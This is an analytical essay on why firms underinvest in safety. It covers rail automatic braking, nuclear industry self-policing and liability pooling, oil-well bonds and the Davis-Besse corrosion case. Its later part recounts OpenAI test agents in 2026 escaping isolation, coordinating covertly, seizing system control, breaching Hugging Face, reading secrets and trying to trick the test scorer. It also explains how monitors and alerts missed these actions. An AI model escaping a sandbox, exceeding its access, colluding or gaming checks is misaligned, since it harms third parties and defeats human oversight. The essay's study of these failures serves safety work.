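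A regulator can fine or shut down one company that misses a deadline, but doing the same to nearly the whole industry would halt commuter trains and chemical deliveries across the country, so the threat is hard to believe. This weakens the incentive to finish on time long before the deadline arrives. Suppose a railroad can finish on time by spending an extra $50 million, and the fine for lateness is $200 million. If it thinks there is a four-in-five chance that Congress will move the date, the expected fine is $40 million, and waiting is cheaper. Many of the delays had real technical causes, so this reasoning explains at most part of them.

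The new deadline was the end of 2018. Railroads could get up to two more years, but only if they had installed all their equipment and obtained their radio frequencies by then. Regulators could check these steps at each railroad and penalize one that had fallen behind without stopping the rest. The government also supplied about $3.4 billion in grants and loans during the program. On December 29, 2020, the agency announced that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles.

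### Results since 2020

Railroads must now report how often the system stopped a train and can reasonably be assumed to have prevented an accident. The Federal Register notice *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) explains why regulators want these figures every three months but gives no totals. A total could overstate the number of accidents prevented, because some engineers would have braked a few seconds later without help.

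Accident rates have improved, but it is hard to tell how much automatic braking contributed. The Association of American Railroads, the railroads' own trade group, reports in *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* (2026) that accidents involving human error fell by nearly 20% in a year. It credits this partly to automation in general. Automatic braking had been running everywhere required since 2020, so its installation cannot by itself explain a sudden drop in 2025. A more direct test would count the four kinds of accident the system is meant to stop. The NTSB investigated about three of these a year before installation was complete, enough for a large fall to become visible within several years.

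The system itself also fails. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) reports that in 2023 faults outside the locomotive kept the system from starting on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, and that eight wider outages each affected several trains. The system can also brake trains unnecessarily, and the agency's *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (2026) describes methods for measuring the resulting disruption. Running costs are hard to check because commuter railroads do not have to report them separately, according to GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024).

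Some of the business benefits have appeared. In *AAR ASLRRA Comment on PTC Systems NPRM* (2025), two railroad associations say that some fuel-saving software works only when positive train control is on, and that without this software an average Union Pacific train between Chicago and Los Angeles would burn over 600 more gallons of fuel. BNSF has voluntarily added the system to 2,801 miles of track. The associations were arguing against stricter rules on outages, so they had a reason to stress the system's value, but BNSF did spend money on the extension. BNSF had already paid for the software, the central office and equipment on its locomotives, so each extra mile was much cheaper than the first ones. Its decision shows that extending the system can be worthwhile, but not that the original $15 billion was.

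## The nuclear power industry after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments, and about half of one reactor's core melted. By the end of the year, American reactor owners had set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They have paid for it for more than four decades, whereas Texas power plant owners let their voluntary winter precautions lapse between freezes. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island.

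### Why one accident threatened every owner

The bill for harm to the public was small. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million they had available, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that the owners founded INPO because federal law had made them one another's insurers. That law mattered later, but in 1979 ordinary insurance covered the claims, so no owner had to pay for another's accident.

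The larger threat came from regulators and the public. After the accident, the NRC inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. According to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, this closer monitoring led to shutdowns lasting several years in the late 1980s at plants the agency considered unsafe. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan had similar effects abroad, ending hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and prompting Germany to close all its reactors. Voters and politicians rarely distinguish between a well-run reactor and a badly run one, so a careless owner puts the whole industry's licenses at risk.

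The accident also showed owners how poorly insured they were against damage to their own plants. Insurance broker Marsh's *5 lessons from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident* says that cover was limited to $200 million in 1979, far less than the accident cost, and that many owners had no insurance for lost income. In 1980 the industry set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by the companies it insures.

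### How INPO works

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, and its recommendations included an industry program to set and police safety standards. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December 1979, according to *Our history*, an account of its origins. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member.

INPO collects operating data from all its members. About every two years, it sends a team of experienced operators, some on loan from other plants, to inspect each site. It also passes on lessons from abroad through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The pooled records of the country's 94 operating reactors can reveal rare faults that the staff of a single plant might never see.

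After each inspection INPO rates the plant, with 1 as the best score. It does not publish the ratings, but it shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive with a poor rating therefore has to face colleagues whose own businesses could be ruined by an accident at his plant. Managers and workers at Arkansas Nuclear One raised their plant's rating from 3 (out of 4) to 1 in two years, according to IBEW, the electrical workers' union.

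INPO cannot fine a member or close a plant, but Camacho reports that insurers use its standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney says an owner outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up the plant after an accident, and only NEIL sells it. An owner that lost this insurance would violate its license conditions.

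The NRC relies on INPO for part of its work, including oversight of training programs for operators and maintenance staff. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Because the results stay private, members can show INPO's staff their weaknesses more freely than they would show a regulator, but the public has to take INPO's ratings on trust.

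INPO members also benefit in years without a crisis. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says an emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million even when nothing serious is wrong. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Place has an interest in the $10 million claim, but it helps explain why finance departments tolerate the expense. A worn hook on a PG&E tower cost the company nothing until it broke, while a faulty pump at a reactor can stop the plant's income at once.

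### Every owner pays for any owner's accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much reactor owners can owe the public after an accident and spreads the cost among them. As of July 2025, the money would come in four stages:

1. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year.
2. If claims exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
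3. If a court finds that claims may exceed the first two sums, owners can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Congress then decides whether to provide further relief.

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage outside the plant. Insurers pay $500 million, and each reactor's owner, including the one whose reactor failed, pays about $47 million. The safeguard in the worked example cost $20 million and cut the yearly risk by 1.5 percentage points. If the owner of the failed reactor had bought it, that owner's expected saving on these payments would have been only $0.7 million a year, while the owners of the other 94 reactors would together have had an expected saving of about $67 million a year. The risk in the example is far too high for a real reactor, but the saving would be divided in the same way at any risk.

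Pooling therefore weakens each owner's liability incentive to prevent an accident at his own plant, and gives the other owners a reason to watch him. This would be a bad arrangement without inspections, but INPO gives the owners a way to act on their shared interest, although each also worries about losing his own reactor.

Because payments are limited, no one takes full account of the harm an accident could cause. *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, argues that federal policy steers owners toward preventing meltdowns, which destroy their reactors, and away from reducing the harm if one happens. After Fukushima, American owners spent many millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators to keep reactor cores cool, but nothing on filters to catch radioactive material. Filters are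 a clear example of a safeguard that matters only in a crisis, because they add nothing to a plant's output and come into use only after the reactor is lost.

### The judgment-proof problem

Price-Anderson also addresses a problem that fines cannot solve, which is that some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they could cause. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Because the utility can lose only what it has, it may build a plant that should not exist and then spend too little on safety.

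Efficient care minimizes x + p(x)·ℓ, where x is spending on precaution, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and ℓ is the loss it would cause. A risk-neutral, judgment-proof firm replaces ℓ with its own assets, y, because it cannot lose more than it owns. If ℓ is $5 billion and y is $100 million, the firm refuses any precaution whose benefit to society is less than fifty times its cost. Raising its legal liability from $1 billion to $5 billion does not change its choice, because it could not pay either sum.

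Insurance could correct this, but firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a firm with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, so 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines when it helps for governments to make insurance compulsory. If insurers can see how careful a firm is, they can charge careless firms more, which leads firms to take more care. If they cannot, insurance may make firms less careful, since the insurer pays for accidents. Compulsory insurance may also keep firms with little money out of worthwhile activities.

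### Texas oil and gas producers

In June 2001, the Texas legislature required every oil and gas producer to post a bond, a guarantee from a third party that pays if the producer does not clean up. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the way the state introduced this requirement to measure its effects.

Each producer had to comply when it renewed its yearly license between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the rule would apply to them, and Boomhower could compare producers that already had bonds with others that did not yet need them. Output at the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% when the rule began to apply to them. Renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output.

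Many small firms left the industry. Boomhower estimates that 14.9% of firms stopped operating in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.2% the year before and 5.5% the year after. The rate was 28.3% among the smallest fifth of firms and 7.1% among the largest fifth, whose rate was about the same as the year before. The environmental record also improved.

| Outcome | Change | Comparison |
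|---|---|---|
| Wells that departing firms left unplugged, per lease | −65% | Three years before and after March 2003 |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | −25% | Three years before and after June 2001 |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | −69% | Statewide, 1996–2006 |
| Blowouts, measured against the change in Louisiana | −51% | Both states, 1996–2006 |

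The evidence is strongest for abandoned wells, which fell from about 16 a month to about 3 when the first producers subject to the rule began to leave. The blowout figures are less certain because Boomhower could not match blowouts to individual firms and had to rely on state totals. The Louisiana figures help rule out a national trend, although they are noisy.

Some of the improvement came because the requirement pushed careless firms out of the industry, not because it made firms more careful. Premiums depended on a producer's finances and safety record, and according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the small firms with the worst records left. Larger firms with better records took over most of their production.

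Insurers could judge Texas producers by their records because spills and violations are common. Meltdowns are so rare that nuclear insurers can learn almost nothing from a reactor's accident record, so they need INPO's inspections.

Firms can also pass a liability on to someone who cannot pay it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a nationwide study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that owners often sell low-revenue wells to firms with less revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a sale. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

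### Reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, several states stopped setting electricity prices for power plants, and about half of American reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those that stayed regulated. This comparison controls for industry-wide trends, and she also adjusted for differences in size and technology.

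Hausman looked at unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' radiation doses. All four fell at the plants that changed hands, relative to the others. Those plants also produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points of what they could have produced at full power. She thinks the profit lost during shutdowns explains both results. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so a company selling at market prices loses much of its profit whenever a fault stops the reactor, while a utility that can recover its costs from customers loses less.

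Researchers disagree about how much safety improved. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examined the unplanned shutdowns after correcting problems in the data and methods. It found a much smaller improvement, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Neither analysis found that safety got worse, so there is good evidence that the sales did no visible harm, but weaker evidence that they helped.

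Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown, so she used small failures as a guide. They may be a poor guide where an owner has reason to fix small faults and ignore a rare large one. She also warns that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and may not hold for a plant near the end of its life, which has little future profit to protect.

### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

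Avoiding lost output can also conflict with safety, because some inspections require a shutdown. In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they did not need to. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until its reactor stopped for refueling at the end of March 2002.

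The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then compromised on a mid-February shutdown. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the agency had no guidance for such a decision and relied on a flawed estimate that understated the risk. Even that estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC normally accepted.

When the plant shut down, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining had given way, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had then failed.

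A six-week extension could not have caused such a hole. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC inspection team found signs of corrosion going back at least to 1998 and several missed chances to spot it. NRC inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and in clogged air monitors without recognizing what they meant. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the company less. INPO's inspections did not prevent the corrosion either.

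The regulator may also have been reluctant to act. Its inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, though the NRC's chairman sharply disputed this, according to ENR, a construction industry magazine. In its first 28 years, the agency had ordered only one operating plant to close, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep.

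FirstEnergy gained little from the delay. Six weeks of output from the 882 MW reactor would have brought in about $27 million, assuming a price of $30 per MWh. The plant then stayed closed for two years. The company spent about $600 million, according to NBC News' *Nuclear plant owner fined $28 million*, and paid the NRC a record $5.45 million fine. It later agreed to $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects, and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*. An earlier, more thorough inspection would have greatly reduced the cost of the closure and repairs, which made up most of the loss.

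### Which conditions AI laboratories share

INPO is now struggling to recruit companies that resemble AI laboratories more than utilities. Camacho found that only one of nine startups in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. A startup with no running reactor gains nothing from fewer shutdowns. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, while Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to join within the year. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to cut inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. If a startup has an accident, the damage to the industry will also hurt the INPO members that built that culture.

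Frontier AI laboratories are also exposed to one another's mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry. But rivals could also gain customers from the laboratory that had the accident, which would partly offset the harm to them. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI laboratories compete directly, and sharing a method for controlling a model may also help a rival improve its product. Competition need not prevent cooperation, since INPO survived the sale of half the country's reactors into competitive markets, but those plants all sold the same product, electricity.

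Safety is harder to measure at AI laboratories than at nuclear plants. Reactors are similar enough that inspectors can compare their fires, shutdowns and radiation doses, and these small failures cost the owner money. Laboratories have no agreed measures like these. A weakness in how a laboratory protects its model weights may cost nothing until someone steals them, so better security does not pay for itself through smoother operations.

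The AI industry's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices and helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This resembles INPO's exchange of operating experience, but none of these activities involves inspecting members' laboratories or showing chief executives one another's ratings. A member that ignores the guidance also doesn't risk losing insurance it needs to stay in business.

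Two proposals would put the missing financial pressure on AI developers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favors a single specialized insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual like NEIL. He expects it to form only if governments make such coverage compulsory. Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, which Trout cites, would make the leading developers jointly pay for harm beyond what the responsible firm can afford, much as reactor owners do.

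A pool of AI laboratories would be much smaller than the nuclear one. With six equal members, each would bear a sixth of the shared bill instead of about a hundredth, so it would have more reason to be careful and to insist on inspecting the other five. But only six companies' assets would back the pool, and if a catastrophe's damages exceeded their combined wealth, none of them could pay the rest.

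## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running programs as it goes. OpenAI learned what its agents had done nine days after the break-in began. Its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, and the company already used monitoring software elsewhere that might have caught the problem in time.

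The damage was small compared with the earlier cases. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. Similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm, and OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". The case is useful mainly because OpenAI has published an almost day-by-day account of what its staff saw and decided.

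### What OpenAI switched off for the tests

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. It runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Filters that block dangerous work would make a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI turned them off. It also left out the standing instructions it gives to the models customers use and the software that reviews those models' riskier actions.

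OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that experiments after the breach showed the customer version's software and instructions can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

Leaving them out was reasonable in a test of a model's maximum capability, but it left OpenAI entirely dependent on isolation and monitoring. Complete isolation was inconvenient because some research needed limited access to outside software or web pages. Monitoring did not have this drawback, since software can watch an agent without changing its score.

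### Warning signs from May to July

The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 gives the following sequence.

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
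| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, canceled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
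| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests that day |
| July 20–21 | Staff connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

The June 27 alert is the hardest to explain. The tool worked, and the staff who investigated found the right test and the message board, but they still advised letting the test run. OpenAI's account includes their advice but not their reasons. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so they may have seen the activity as a normal part of the test. Railtrack's managers had come to see broken rails in much the same way.

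The July 5 discovery was more serious because it showed that agents could take over part of OpenAI's research systems. Staff repaired the weakness, reported it to the software's developer, and restarted the tests within about two days. The next day, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet again. If the leaders of the response had known what the team saw in May, they would have had reason to suspect that the problem went beyond one faulty server. Agents had already reached the internet at least six weeks earlier, and separate agents were sharing what they learned.

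Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

OpenAI's agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code without setting off an alarm at OpenAI. The company discovered its agents' connection to the breach only because an alert went off when agents attacked its own internal systems again on July 19. Whatever the reason, OpenAI was better at noticing harm to itself than harm its agents did to others, as one would expect when much of the loss falls on someone else.

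OpenAI responded slowly even on the day it caught the problem. The alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, the passwords and keys that programs use to reach other systems. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff must pause an activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they can show it is a false alarm. If staff had applied that rule on July 19, they would have paused the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

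### The monitors that did not cover these tests

Current models write out much of their reasoning as they work, in a text called a chain of thought. OpenAI's reasoning monitors read this text along with the agent's actions and flag signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. Before the breach, OpenAI ran them on most of its internal use of coding agents and on many of its main training runs, but it gave less attention to research work than to coding. It did not run the monitors on the July tests.

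OpenAI's main finding is that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This would have left time to stop the tests.

There is reason to discount this claim somewhat, because OpenAI reviewed old records after the breach and used what it learned to improve its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behavior. If its current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident that had helped shape it. The version available in June might have done worse.

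On the other hand, the agents' reasoning contained clear warning signs. One agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", before the attack went further. Outside reviewers of the transcripts also found that agents were often explicit about trying to trick the software that scored the test. A monitor did not need to be very sophisticated to notice this. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that watching what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". Delangue may not be impartial, since his company was attacked, but OpenAI's use of the monitors elsewhere supports his view.

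An alert alone would not have been enough, however. Staff received one on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and the test continued. A monitor prevents harm only if someone is available to read its alerts, has the authority to stop the test, and is expected to use that authority.

That makes monitoring more expensive than the software alone. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 30,000 and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert about one in a thousand. Staff would have thirty false alarms to clear, which at half an hour each would take fifteen hours of skilled work, some of it at night. Each alarm they could not clear in time would also stop a test that somebody was waiting for. OpenAI has not published its monitors' false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether this burden is trivial or serious.

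### Pressure to release on time

Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a story by New York Times reporters who saw the messages, executives told the employees the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

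This is the closest thing in the public record to a decision to put off a safeguard. As in the worked example at the start, the company would bear the whole burden of the safeguard, a later release, but only part of the harm it might prevent. The emails are stronger evidence than later recollections because the employees wrote them before anyone knew how the tests would end. But reporters, like accident investigators, mostly see the warnings that came true, so judging the executives fairly would require knowing how many similar messages they received and how specific this one was.

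David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, made a broader criticism when he resigned in the autumn. He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) includes these remarks and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures.

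Robinson's argument resembles Network Rail's reason for moving from "find and fix" to "predict and prevent". Learning from failures works well while each failure is small and the next is no worse, but it works badly when a system's abilities grow between failures, because the lesson from a small incident comes too late to help with a large one.

### What OpenAI paid for and what it stopped

OpenAI tightened its safeguards within weeks.

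- Monitoring: it now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
- Response: it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.
- Isolation: it runs high-risk programs in separate virtual computers behind two independent layers of network control, and is cutting back the outside connections available to research systems.
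- Pauses: on July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible for the breach. It also paused some training of models intended for release for two weeks, and moved staff to security and safety work.

OpenAI held its largest planned training run for longer. The company's *Path to Astra* gives the restart date as August 28, more than five weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach.

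OpenAI does not attribute all of these measures to the Hugging Face breach. It had also concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the pause was due to the breach. But OpenAI seems unlikely to have extended its monitors so quickly without the breach, given that employees had asked for better monitoring months before.

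The only published cost figure is for the investigation. In early August, OpenAI staff said they had used 3 million GPU-hours (hours of work by the specialized chips that run AI models) to search more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this was worth $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and she put the likely cost at about $7 million. OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget instead of buying more, but that would still have a cost, because the same chips could have done other research.

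The remaining costs are probably much larger. OpenAI refers to "significant cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion, replace stolen credentials and repair its systems because of a test it had not known about. Forlini also reported that agents had breached four other services.

OpenAI also changed who does its safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* presents the case for moving specialists in biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and specialists who work beside engineers see problems sooner. The events of May to July give this argument only limited support, because the people who noticed the problem were already close to the tests, but the information did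 not reach those who could order a halt. Moving specialists does not solve that unless someone also has a duty to pass their warnings upward.

### What METR and Redwood Research reviewed

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment and received more than a thousand complete transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

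They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent's odd behavior might escape notice among tens of thousands, but this activity involved hundreds of agents and continued for days without alerting anyone at OpenAI.

The review was narrower than a full accident investigation. It covered June 26 to July 13 and concentrated on the last week. It left out the earlier incidents during training, the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. So Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claim about the extra day of warning, or examine why staff let the test continue in June and who approved the restart in July. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information, but the reviewers stated that, except where they noted otherwise,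 it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI set the limits on dates for the METR and Redwood review and did not release the instructions it gave the agents. By contrast, the federal investigators of the San Bruno explosion chose their own questions and followed the evidence back to a weld made in 1956. The review provides good evidence about what the agents did but almost none about how OpenAI made its spending decisions.

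### Was it underinvestment?

Whether OpenAI underinvested by running the tests without monitors depends on the date, because it knew much more in July than in May.

OpenAI's judgment in May was defensible. Nobody had recorded a group of AI agents attacking another company without instructions, so staff had no examples from which to estimate the risk. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and believed it worked, but the agents got past it by using flaws that the software's developer did not know about. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. Anthropic later found that its models had also breached real systems during tests, which suggests the misjudgment was common in the industry.

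Unknown flaws are only a partial excuse. A company cannot repair a flaw it has not found, but all large software has flaws, so it can assume one exists and use monitors as well as barriers to catch anyone exploiting it. The claim about underestimated abilities has a similar weakness. OpenAI ran the tests because it did not know how well the models could hack, so it needed precautions suited to models that were very good at it.

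By July 7, running the tests without monitors had become much harder to defend. Staff had seen agents reach the internet, traced suspicious activity to a test, and found that agents controlled part of the research systems. Two employees had already told executives that monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI also had suitable monitors in daily use, so it only needed to extend them and assign people to respond. On this evidence, restarting the tests without monitors was probably underinvestment, even though the first decision to run them that way may not have been.

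The cost of waiting can be compared with what followed. Suppose OpenAI had kept the tests closed for another seven days to extend its monitors, and that a day of delay costs the company the same whether it affects tests or training. The later pause lasted fourteen days. Counting only those two delays, waiting would have paid off if it reduced the chance of a breach by at least

7 days ÷ 14 days = 50 percentage points

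If the work had taken only two days, a reduction of 14 points would have been enough. Counting the investigation, the longer hold on the largest training run and the losses at Hugging Face would lower these thresholds. They would be higher if OpenAI would have paused part of its training anyway because of Astra. Extending the monitors to all the relevant work took longer than two days, since the company was still doing it in late August, but covering one high-risk group of tests might not have.

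As another rough check, the investigation bill of about $7 million would by itself have justified spending $700,000 on monitoring that lowered the chance of such a breach by ten percentage points. That may be enough for the computing power to monitor one group of tests, but probably not for a permanent round-the-clock team. The case for the team depends on the larger harm a future breach could cause.

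Some of the failure had little to do with money. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in governance as well as monitoring, and much of the record fits that reading. It would have cost very little to require the team that saw trouble in May to tell the security leaders, or to require staff to stop a test when they could not explain an alert. Adding the missing gas facilities to Texas utilities' lists of critical customers would also have cost little. A larger safety budget does not automatically produce such rules, and it does not include the cost of delaying a release.

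OpenAI could settle much of what remains uncertain by publishing what it would have cost to extend the monitors before July, how often they raise false alarms, why on-call staff let the June test continue, and what the people who approved the July 7 restart knew. Hugging Face could publish its losses. California has since sued OpenAI over the breach, and the case may make some of these records public.

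METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. AI laboratories could use a shared record of such incidents the way reactor owners use INPO's pooled records. To help with budgets, the record would also have to include tests that went well, alerts that staff correctly dismissed, and the cost of each safeguard.

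## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute for safety research

In July 2023, three years before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of its existing compute to research on controlling future AI systems. Compute is the computing power laboratories use to train, study and run models, and safety researchers compete for it with the teams that build and sell those models. Less than a year later, OpenAI dissolved the team it had set up for this research. People who knew the team said it had never received anything close to a fifth.

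### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. Leike gave mid-2027 as the target date in an interview the same month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

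OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more chips. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, and it described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. On a fair reading, other teams could use the promised compute for superintelligence alignment, but not for ordinary product safety. People often misremember the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's compute for one team.

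### What the team received

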